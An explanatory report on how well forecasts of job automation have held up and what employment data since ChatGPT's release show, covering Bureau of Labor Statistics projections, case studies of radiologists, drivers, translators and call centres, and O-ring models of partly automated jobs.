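The Bureau starts with a projection for each industry and then estimates which occupations will make up its workforce. An occupation can therefore shrink because its industry shrinks or because the industry starts to employ fewer people in that occupation.

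An early evaluation compared the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected growth categories for 338 occupations with their actual growth from 1988 to 2000. The projected category was right for 87 occupations and one step off for another 100. For 12, it was as far off as possible, for example when the Bureau projected much faster growth than average and the occupation declined.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, published in April 2026, reports that the Bureau's 2014–24 projections correctly predicted whether an occupational group would grow or decline in 86 per cent of cases. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so predicting growth for all of them would have been correct in about 82 per cent of cases. The Bureau also compared its projections with a simple model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. The gaps between projected and actual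 shares added up to 19.6 percentage points for the Bureau's projections and 21.1 for the simple model, so the Bureau's total was about 7 per cent smaller.

The economist Maxim Massenkoff studied the longer record of the Occupational Outlook Handbook, the Bureau's career guide. He found that it projected the direction of change correctly about 70 per cent of the time, according to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the NPR podcast The Indicator from Planet Money. Over two decades, the third of occupations with the best projections grew by 57 per cent, and the third with the worst grew by 12 per cent. That is a large difference for somebody choosing a career, but growing occupations often keep growing, so a forecaster who extended past trends might have found much of the same difference.

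Handel's figures allow a rough check of this for 26 of the occupations he lists.

| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Bureau's projection for 2008–18 | Actual change 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Surgeons | −8% | +17% | −30% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Lawyers | +20% | +13% | +9% |
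| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |

A forecast that repeated each occupation's growth of 1999 to 2009 would have been more accurate than the Bureau's for 13 of the 26 occupations and less accurate for the other 13. It would have been more accurate for all five occupations that lost more than a fifth of their jobs. The sample is small, commentators chose the occupations because they looked vulnerable, and the earlier figures come from a survey that leaves out the self-employed. Still, the Bureau seems to have been slow to recognise steep declines, which workers in threatened jobs most need to know about.

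The Bureau's errors also tended to cancel out. Together, Handel's occupations grew by 7.5 per cent against a projection of 7.8 per cent, even though individual projections were often wrong by 20 percentage points or more. The accurate total mainly shows that the Bureau can project growth for a large block of the workforce.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was very pessimistic about radiologists' job prospects over the next five to ten years. A paper in a leading radiology journal said that in a few years there might be "no specialty called radiology".

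Handel cites American Medical Association counts of 36,493 radiologists who mainly cared for patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Radiologists' share of all physicians fell from 4.55 per cent in 2010 to 4.26 per cent in 2019, but the decline had started before Hinton spoke. Handel's counts stop three years into Hinton's ten-year forecast, so they don't cover the end of it. The ten years ended in 2026, and the specialty still exists. That year, Autor and Thompson used radiology as their example of a job with many tasks besides reading X-rays.

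Hinton was closer to right about the technology than about the job. Handel cites numerous papers in which AI read medical images as well as radiologists or better. But a set of test images covers far less than a radiology department sees, and a system that reads one kind of scan very well may not be able to read others, so Hinton was partly wrong about the technology too. Demand for radiologists also depends on what insurers pay for, how old the population is and how many radiologists retire.

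### Drivers

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the automation of driving. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. By 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars, and in 2013 Frey and Osborne cited the example as a warning about underestimating machines. They and their machine learning experts labelled taxi, bus and delivery drivers as automatable. Atalay recalls that Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, predicted in 2012 that autonomous cars would be widely available within five years.

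Driverless cars were not widely available in 2017. By November 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its cars were not using freeways at the time, because California had barred them after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo had then paused freeway rides nationwide. A driver who gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week gives 80 rides, so Waymo's weekly total is roughly the work of 6,000 full-time drivers. That is enough to affect taxi work in a few cities, but it is very small compared with the country's driving jobs.

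Many commentators expected long-haul trucks to go driverless first. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.8 million in 2008 to just over 2 million in 2019. Some estimates of the jobs at risk had used a broader category of about 3 million drivers, which includes those who also sell goods and those who drive smaller vehicles. Even the heavy-truck category includes local drivers, such as those who drive cement mixers.

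Driverless vehicles arrived later than Brin predicted, and there are still too few of them to tell whether they will cause the job losses that commentators predicted. In the meantime, satellite navigation has reduced taxi drivers' pay.

### Translators

Frey and Osborne gave interpreters and translators a 0.38 probability of computerisation, in their moderate band. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the occupation to grow by 22 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and it grew by 49 per cent, from 50,900 jobs to 76,100. According to Handel's article for the Bureau, its projections assumed that globalisation would keep raising businesses' demand for translation. Machine translation improved greatly over that decade, but in 2018 there was good evidence that it was not destroying translators' jobs.

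The trend has since reversed. The Bureau projected 92,900 jobs for 2029, up from 77,400 in 2019, but the number had fallen to 73,900 by 2025. Broady and colleagues, whose data leave out the self-employed, found that employment fell 9 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Average pay rose 14 per cent, less than consumer prices and less than the 21 per cent average for their moderate-risk occupations.

Jobs and real pay fell together, as Autor and Thompson would expect when an occupation loses tasks without becoming more expert. The pandemic may have contributed by stopping travel and moving meetings online. Even so, the case is a reason for caution about retrospective tests in general. Employment can grow for years while a technology spreads, because demand keeps up, and then fall when the technology can do more of the work or demand grows more slowly.

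### Whether the forecasts were only early

Frey and Osborne can reply that nobody has yet refuted them. Their forecast period of a decade or two runs to about 2033, and they did not promise that any particular job would disappear by a particular year. Machines have also improved greatly since 2018, when Coelli and Borland's data end. ITIF's 2022 article mocked AI because it could make pictures but not lay carpet.

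This reply has some force against tests of the total number of jobs lost, but much less against tests of ranking. If high scores meant that automation would come sooner, the high-scoring occupations should already have fallen behind, and they did so only slightly once routine work is taken into account. Capabilities also arrived in a different order from the one Frey and Osborne expected. They gave writers and authors a 4 per cent chance of computerisation and roofers a 90 per cent chance. In the Copilot data that Broady and colleagues use, writers have one of the highest AI scores and roofers one of the lowest. Copilot does no physical work, so its data are weak evidence of whether a robot could do a roofer's job. But machines began to do writers' creative work early, although Frey and Osborne had expected that kind of work to be automated last.

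Hinton and Brin both dated their forecasts. Brin's did not come true on time, and the ten years Hinton allowed have passed without the collapse he expected. Even failed forecasts like these are more useful than undated ones, because other people can learn from how far off they were. An undated forecast that a job will eventually disappear may well be true, but it is little help to a student deciding this year whether to spend five years training for that job.

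### What narrow technologies can show about general ones

The retrospective tests mostly compare occupations with one another. If a technology cut the demand for labour by a tenth in every occupation, employment would fall everywhere, but these tests would show no difference between jobs with high and low risk scores. A weak correlation between risk scores and job loss is therefore evidence against the ranking of occupations, but little evidence about the effect on total employment. ITIF's observation that the United States added 16 million jobs after 2013 does concern total employment, but the technologies of those years could do only a small part of the work that people were paid for.

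The Bureau's projections assume full employment in the final year, so they allocate workers among occupations without estimating whether there will be enough work for all of them. This assumption mattered little between 2014 and 2024, when the economy grew faster than the Bureau had expected. Under broad automation, whether there will be enough work is the main question, so the Bureau's record is a limited guide to that case.

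Several of the forces that protected jobs in these cases also depend on machines being able to do only some tasks. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because systems that read images leave consultations and unusual cases to them. Translators gained jobs for a decade because people were still needed to meet much of the growing demand. Neither force would protect jobs if machines could also do the remaining tasks and meet the additional demand. Scholl and Hanson nevertheless concluded that "workers have little to fear" if an automation revolution comes, since past increases in automation had not reduced pay or employment. But they had found no revolution in their data, and the lack of a measurable effect from a small change is poor evidence about the effects of a large one.

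The delay between machines becoming able to do a task and employers using them for it may be a better guide to broad automation. Self-driving vehicles were successfully demonstrated in 2005, but 21 years later driverless rides are still a small part of all driving. Regulators, accidents, the cost of a fleet and the difficulty of unusual situations all slowed adoption, and a general technology would meet some of the same obstacles. The delay could be much shorter for office work, because people can use a new model on computers they already own. For translation, a 20-year estimate based on driving would already be wrong.

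## Employment and hiring since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI

Economists now have more than three years of employment data from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of them sort occupations by AI exposure score, compare how employment changed in the more and less exposed ones after the release, and ask whether AI explains the difference. This method works only if employment in the two groups would have changed similarly without AI, and much of the debate among researchers is about whether it would have.

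Most studies find that employment in exposed occupations has not collapsed. Young workers have had more trouble getting exposed jobs than other jobs, but studies differ on how much of that trouble AI has caused.

### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings from Eloundou's team, and tracked employment in each group by age.

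Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

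The 19 per cent is the relative gap that opened between employment in more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. By June 2026 those 57 jobs had become about 51, and the other 43 had become about 47, so total employment in the age group fell by only 2 per cent. Some young people who failed to get an exposed job presumably took a less exposed one, which widens the gap by raising less exposed employment as exposed employment falls. That is unlikely to explain all the growth in less exposed jobs, because older workers' employment in them grew too.

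Employment in these occupations fell mostly because firms hired fewer people. Young workers left their jobs less often after 2022, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed by exposure. The payroll data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares. Employers are also slow to cut wages, so a fall in demand for young workers could easily reduce hiring years before it reduces pay.

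Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's logs to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Occupations one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over had about 10 per cent weaker employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 per cent weaker growth among those aged 26 to 30, with an effect close to zero for older workers. Working alongside Claude was not clearly linked to young people's employment, but was linked to slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

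One explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and makes tacit knowledge from experience more valuable. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this link is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for how many graduates an occupation employs. The link between tacit knowledge and faster employment growth for experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment.

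### Unemployment and job-finding in household surveys

Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30 per cent who have none. Observed exposure counts only tasks that people already use Claude for at work. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

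Because the survey is small, the comparison can detect only effects of roughly 1 percentage point or more. The researchers would see unemployment in the exposed group double from 3 to 6 per cent, as the national rate doubled in the Great Recession, but they could easily miss a rise from 3 to 3.8 per cent. In a quarter of the American labour force, that smaller rise would put more than 300,000 additional people out of work.

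The same survey gave different results for hiring. Each month about 2 per cent of people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in an occupation with no observed exposure, and that share stayed steady. The share starting a job in a highly exposed occupation began to decline relative to it in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the share for highly exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a result that Anthropic calls "just barely" statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. This fits the payroll evidence quite well, given that the two teams used different data and measures of exposure.

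The Yale Budget Lab regularly assesses the whole workforce, tracking the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure and whether the unemployed increasingly come from exposed jobs, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. Neither had changed much by late 2025. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) adds that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI came into wide use. The lab's June 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

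Yale's results and the payroll results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an 11 per cent fall in 57 per cent of their jobs removes at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs. A tracker of broad groups' shares of the whole workforce would barely show a change that small.

### Why slow hiring can leave unemployment unchanged

Suppose a translation agency employs 100 people and 20 of them leave in an ordinary year to retire, move or take other jobs. If the agency hires 20 replacements, it stays the same size. If AI lets it hire only 8, it has 88 employees a year later without dismissing anyone.

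The 12 people the agency would otherwise have hired are hard to find in the statistics. The Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation, so a graduate who has never had a job cannot count as an unemployed translator. Another may take a café job and count as employed, and if she loses that job, the survey will list her as a former café worker. Others may stay at university or stop looking for work, and the unemployment rate excludes anyone who is not looking.

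A flat unemployment rate among experienced translators would be weak evidence that AI had not reduced demand for translators. Hiring data are more informative, but hiring also falls when fewer people leave their jobs, as has happened across the US economy since 2022. Firms then have fewer places to fill, and people entering the labour market suffer most, whatever the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where hiring patterns differ less between exposed and unexposed work. They take this as evidence that a general slowdown does not fully explain the gap.

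### Government records

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to government records of their employers, pay and hours. They compared workers by whether and how their employers had adopted chatbots, rather than relying only on an index of exposure to AI. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time.

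The Danish results are the strongest evidence that early chatbots changed little for the people who used them at work. But their estimates of earnings and hours mostly cover people who already had jobs, while the American gap is among people trying to get one. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before much of the widening in that gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

Studies of American government records give mixed results. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study by Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although some of the decline may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis, however, found that employment up to 2024 grew more in sectors with higher exposure. Both results can be true, since a growing sector may still hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention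 a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and others, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates. Some firms may therefore be laying off workers too, although ADP's records mainly show slower hiring.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and the comparison group

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think higher interest rates are the better explanation. According to a Brookings Institution review of the research, Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern.

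Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation responded to past rate changes. Builders' jobs are much more sensitive than those of most office workers, so the occupations most exposed to AI are generally not the most sensitive to rates. The measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects the production of goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt software firms that depended on cheap investment. But the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall, which interest rates alone would not explain.

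The size of the measured decline depends on the starting date because of the pandemic. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, because people could do those jobs from home. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. The pandemic gain had already disappeared by November 2022, so firms correcting their earlier hiring would explain the first 13 points of the fall much better than the other 17.

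The comparison group is a bigger problem because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Comparing the most and least exposed fifths therefore largely means comparing graduate office work with manual and service work. The table gives Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates of how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

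| Adjustment | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be due to chance |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9. If AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, and 18 is closer to the truth. If graduates have had separate difficulties, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, 9 is the better estimate. The payroll data are not enough to tell which is right. Comparisons within the same firm, which rule out the possibility that exposed young people work for struggling companies, also show an effect in the same direction, but less precisely.

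ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative. In the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. In education, health and public administration, however, the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than unexposed ones, so some young people may have found office work in schools, hospitals and agencies outside ADP's sample. The Census Bureau also changed its weighting for the 2024 survey, and the overall gap is about 5 points in unweighted counts.

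The evidence that best fits AI as a cause is that jobs declined where people hand tasks over to Claude but held up where they work alongside it. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this difference, or why the decline is smaller among older workers. Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell most steeply in the states that use Claude most. Those states probably have more technology companies too, but removing technology firms from the sample barely changes the national result.

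Employers' explanations are less useful. Salesforce's chief executive said in 2025 that the software company had cut 4,000 customer service roles because it needed fewer people. The Brookings review warns that executives gain more by crediting AI for a hiring freeze than by admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

### Missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the actual number as about 31.9 million and the predicted one as 33.4 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Advertisements for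 entry-level jobs were 3 to 8 per cent below their recent average in industries that use AI widely, and virtually unchanged in the economy as a whole.

The Burning Glass researchers attribute the gap to people firms never hired, which matches the payroll evidence, but they caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the trend line. Extending growth from 2005 to 2019 assumes that white-collar work would have kept expanding at the same pace. Slower growth in the number of graduates or in the working-age population would lower the prediction even if AI had no effect.

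White-collar employment fell by 700,000 jobs, while employment in the most exposed occupations in ADP's records grew by 4 per cent. These figures are hard to compare because they cover different but overlapping groups of jobs and slightly different periods. More importantly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample includes only firms that stayed in the records throughout, and these grew faster than firms in the national statistics. Employment in the sample is therefore a poor guide to employment nationally, even if the difference between age groups within it is real.

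### Call centres

Customer service is one of the most exposed occupations on nearly every measure, and many countries have large call-centre industries. According to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, worldwide headcount is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

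That comparison is more convincing than the worldwide total, because interest rates and the pandemic should also have affected other office jobs in the same countries. Of the workers who left for other jobs, only 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

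In the Philippines, by contrast, the outsourcing industry's national association reports that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that cheaper calls lead companies to buy more of them (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). He also notes that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9 per cent in 2021 to about 5 per cent in July 2026. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and unemployment would have fallen during the recovery whether or not AI was displacing call-centre workers.

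Slok's argument depends on demand growing faster than productivity. The Straits Times column cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance raised the number of customer problems that support workers resolved per hour by 15 per cent. At that rate, a centre needs about 13 per cent fewer working hours to handle the same number of problems, so the volume has to rise by 15 per cent to keep everyone employed. The Philippine centres grew by nearly 4 per cent in 2025, so they must have found more than enough work to offset any hours AI saved. Some of that work may have come from call centres in richer countries, in which case growth in Manila and a worldwide decline would be parts of the same change.

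The two sets of figures may also count different people. Revelio relies largely on online professional profiles, which Filipino call-centre workers may not keep up to date, and the association's category includes back-office work as well as calls. The association's figures are for 2025, while Revelio's worldwide decline was steepest in the most recent quarter. The association has also cut its 2028 target for the whole outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The new target still implies growth of about 4 per cent a year, so the cut may only correct an ambitious plan. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also reduce hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

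### Partial adoption and residual work

Employers have so far used AI for a small part of what it can do. In surveys, nearly half of American workers say they use AI, but fewer than a fifth of American firms reported using it at all when Brookings reviewed the evidence. The payroll data end in June 2026, before models such as GPT-6 Astra, and the Danish surveys ended when chatbots mostly drafted text and answered questions. Estimates from these years are therefore closer to a lower limit on current AI's possible effect on employment than to a forecast.

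The payroll findings, if they hold up, suggest that firms first stop hiring beginners for work that AI can do and keep the experienced people they already have. This does not show that people will still be paid for experienced work after broad automation. Firms may be keeping these workers because AI lacks their tacit knowledge, an advantage that broad automation would by definition remove. They may also be keeping them because dismissals are expensive and unpleasant, in which case the protection lasts only until the current staff leave. In any case, the experienced workers of the 2040s would have to come from the beginners firms are hiring now.

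None of these data sets measures whether customers want a person. People who phone call centres often say they would rather talk to a human being, but the company that runs the line decides who answers, and callers can rarely pay extra for a person. Falling headcounts show that many companies find machines cheaper or good enough, but headcounts would fall by much the same amount even if every caller disliked the change.

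## O-ring models of a partly automated job

An exposure score adds up a job's tasks as if none affected the others. Since the 1990s, economists have also had models that multiply the tasks together. In these models, a worker can become more valuable after a machine takes over part of her job, and some economists now argue that exposure scores overstate how many people AI will displace.

### Tasks that multiply

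The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the accident as a model of any production process in which a single mistake can ruin the result.

Kremer measures a worker's quality at a task by the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after she does it. A quality of 0.95 can mean that she does the task perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five, or that she always leaves it with 95 per cent of its value. To find expected output, Kremer multiplies the workers' qualities across all the tasks, then scales the result for capital and the number of tasks. If ten workers each have a quality of 0.95, the product keeps about 60 per cent of its value, compared with about 90 per cent if each has a quality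 of 0.99.

In this kind of production, a firm can't make up for poor work with more of it. In one of Kremer's examples, two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Careful work on one task is also worth more when the other tasks are done well, which is how Kremer explains why secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local ones. The same reasoning applies if machines do some of the tasks.

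### A job with three tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's O-ring model to the tasks of a single worker. She has a fixed amount of time, and the more of it she spends on a task, the better she does it. When a machine takes over a task, it works at a fixed quality, and she spreads her time over her remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

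Suppose a translator spends a third of her day on drafting, a third on revising and a third on working out with clients what they need. Her quality on each task is three times the share of the day she gives it, so she starts with a quality of 1 on all three. Her output is the product of the three qualities, which is also 1. Her agency can rent machines with a quality of 0.8.

| Tasks the machines do | Exposure on a linear index | Translator's quality on each task she keeps | Output | Machine quality needed for this step to raise output |
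|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 1 | – |
| Drafting | 33% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Drafting and revising | 67% | 3 | 1.92 | 0.75 |
| All three | 100% | – | 0.51 | 3 |

When a machine drafts, the translator has half a day for each of her other two tasks, and output is 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.8. When machines also revise, she spends the whole day on clients, and output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92. When machines do all three tasks, output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51.

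The last column uses the same calculations, with the machine's quality as a variable, *q*. If the machine does the drafting, output is 2.25*q*, which is more than 1 if *q* is above 0.44. If it also does the revising, output is 3*q*², which is an improvement if *q* is above 0.75. If it does the client work too, output is *q*³, which is a further improvement only if *q* is above 3. A machine that drafts less than half as well as the translator can therefore be worth using, but one that replaces her completely has to be more than three times as good with clients as she was when she spent a third of the day on them. On a linear index, these three changes are equal steps.

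Gans and Goldfarb also found that firms may adopt machines in batches even if the technology improves smoothly. Suppose the machines have a quality of 1.3 and each rents for 2 units of output. One machine raises output by 1.93, which is less than its rent, but two raise it by 4.07, which is more than their combined rent of 4. The agency therefore rents two or none.

The threshold of 3 is based on output alone, but a firm also considers cost. If the translator costs 100 a day and a machine of quality 0.8 costs 5 a day per task, a unit of output costs 100 when she works alone and about 57 when machines draft and revise. When machines do everything, it costs about 29, because the agency pays 15 for 0.51 units. If output means the number of usable translations, and the agency can tell which ones are usable, it will dismiss her and run more machines. It would keep her in that case only if a machine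 cost more than about 11 a day per task, roughly a ninth of her wage. If output means the quality of one contract that a client will sign, producing more bad versions doesn't help, and the agency will keep her.

### Demand for the output

Higher output per worker can lead a firm to employ more people or fewer, depending on the price elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the quantity customers buy responds to price. If machines cost nothing, the wage is fixed, and competition passes every saving on to customers, then raising output per translator from 1 to *y* cuts the price to 1/*y* of its old level. With an elasticity of *e*, sales rise to *y* to the power *e* times their old level. Dividing by output per translator shows that the number of translators needed changes by a factor of *y* to the power (*e* − 1).

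With machines drafting and revising, *y* is 1.92 and the price falls by 48 per cent. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, sales rise by 39 per cent and the work takes 28 per cent fewer translators. If it is 1.5, sales rise by 166 per cent and the work takes 39 per cent more translators. At exactly 1, the number of translators doesn't change. So employment can rise in one occupation and fall in another with identical tasks, machines and exposure scores, because their customers respond differently to price.

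The elasticity of demand can also change as the price falls. A publisher that doubles its translation budget when the price first halves may have little left to translate when the price halves again. This may be one reason translators' employment grew strongly until 2018 and then declined.

### Where the freed time goes

In the example, the translator puts all her freed time into the tasks she keeps. If she rests instead, machine drafting lowers output from 1 to 0.8. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of people who use these tools at work, finds that many take some of the gain as leisure on the job, and links this to output quotas that are fixed or slow to change. But Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that AI intensifies work or lengthens the day in some settings, and that payroll records can miss such changes.

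The example also assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. A translator who spends three times as long with a client probably does not understand the client three times as well. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output would be 1.2 if a machine only drafted and 1.11 if machines also revised, so the agency would lose by automating the revising. The quality a machine needs would rise from 0.44 to 0.67 at the first step and from 0.75 to 0.87 at the second, but fall from 3 to 1.73 at the third, which makes partial automation harder to justify and full automation easier.

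Assuming that quality is proportional to time gives even odder results in jobs with many tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the model for any number of tasks. In a job with 20 equal tasks, a machine of quality 0.8 that takes over one of them would raise output to 2.1 times its original level, because the worker has about 5 per cent more time for each of the other 19 and the gains multiply. Software that writes a translator's invoices is unlikely to double her output. The direction of the focus effect is plausible, but its size depends on how quality responds to time, which researchers would have to measure job by job.

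Giving up a task can also make workers worse at their remaining tasks. For example, a translator who stops drafting may revise less well because she no longer knows the text as closely. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, models jobs in which doing one task builds skill at related ones. In the model, workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks has little or no effect on output.

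### Average and concentrated exposure

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested a related idea on real firms. In their model, too, a job's tasks complement one another and workers move their effort away from the tasks that AI takes over. AI's direct effect on a firm's demand for an occupation then depends on both the average exposure of its tasks, which generally lowers demand, and the concentration of that exposure (its variance across tasks), which raises demand.

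Suppose two jobs each have three equally important tasks. In one job, every task has an exposure of 0.2. In the other, one task has an exposure of 0.6 and the rest have none. The average is 0.2 for both, so a linear index ranks them equally, but the variance is zero in the even job and 0.08 in the lopsided one. Only a worker in the lopsided job can shift her effort to tasks with no exposure.

Hampole and colleagues measured exposure using résumés and job advertisements that Revelio Labs collected for 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI systems at each firm and used a language model to extract descriptions of about a million applications those people had built. They then matched the descriptions to O\*NET tasks by similarity of meaning. The more closely a firm's applications resembled a task, the less often the related skills appeared in its later advertisements, with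 a drop of about 2 per cent over five years for each standard deviation of exposure.

Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, so simply comparing them could mislead. Hampole and colleagues therefore used the universities each firm had recruited from in 2005 to 2009. State Street had hired mostly from universities in New England, and BNY Mellon mostly from those in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the bank that recruited there could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons largely unrelated to its own prospects.

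A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 per cent. Within firms, employment in the highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1 per cent relative to the least exposed. But firms that adopted more AI grew faster, and because those occupations are more common in these firms, their share of total employment rose slightly.

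This is the best evidence that how exposure is spread across a job's tasks matters as well as its amount. But the data end in 2023, so they largely miss generative AI, and they leave out computing occupations. The method compares jobs with one another, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered employment overall. The benefit of concentration would also disappear under broad automation, because the variance is zero if every task has an exposure of 1.

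### Chains of steps

Handing work back and forth between people and machines also takes time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as steps in a fixed order. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last one. A data scientist might define the business question herself, let AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, then check the report and present it.

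An attempt at a chain succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The person keeps prompting and checking until an attempt works, so the expected time is the time for one check divided by the chance of success.

In one example, three consecutive steps would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time. If each step is considered separately, the first two take less time when the person does them and the last takes less when AI does it, for a total of 35.4 units. But if AI does all three, a check takes 4 units, an attempt succeeds about 26 per cent of the time, and the expected total is 15.6. The person could do the middle step in about half the time she needs to get a correct version from AI, but the firm still gives that step to AI because having her do it would interrupt the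 chain and add another check.

This result is a problem for forecasts that look for tasks machines do badly, because a person can be clearly better than a machine at a task and still lose it. The result depends on the final check catching every earlier mistake and taking about as long for a long chain as for a short one.

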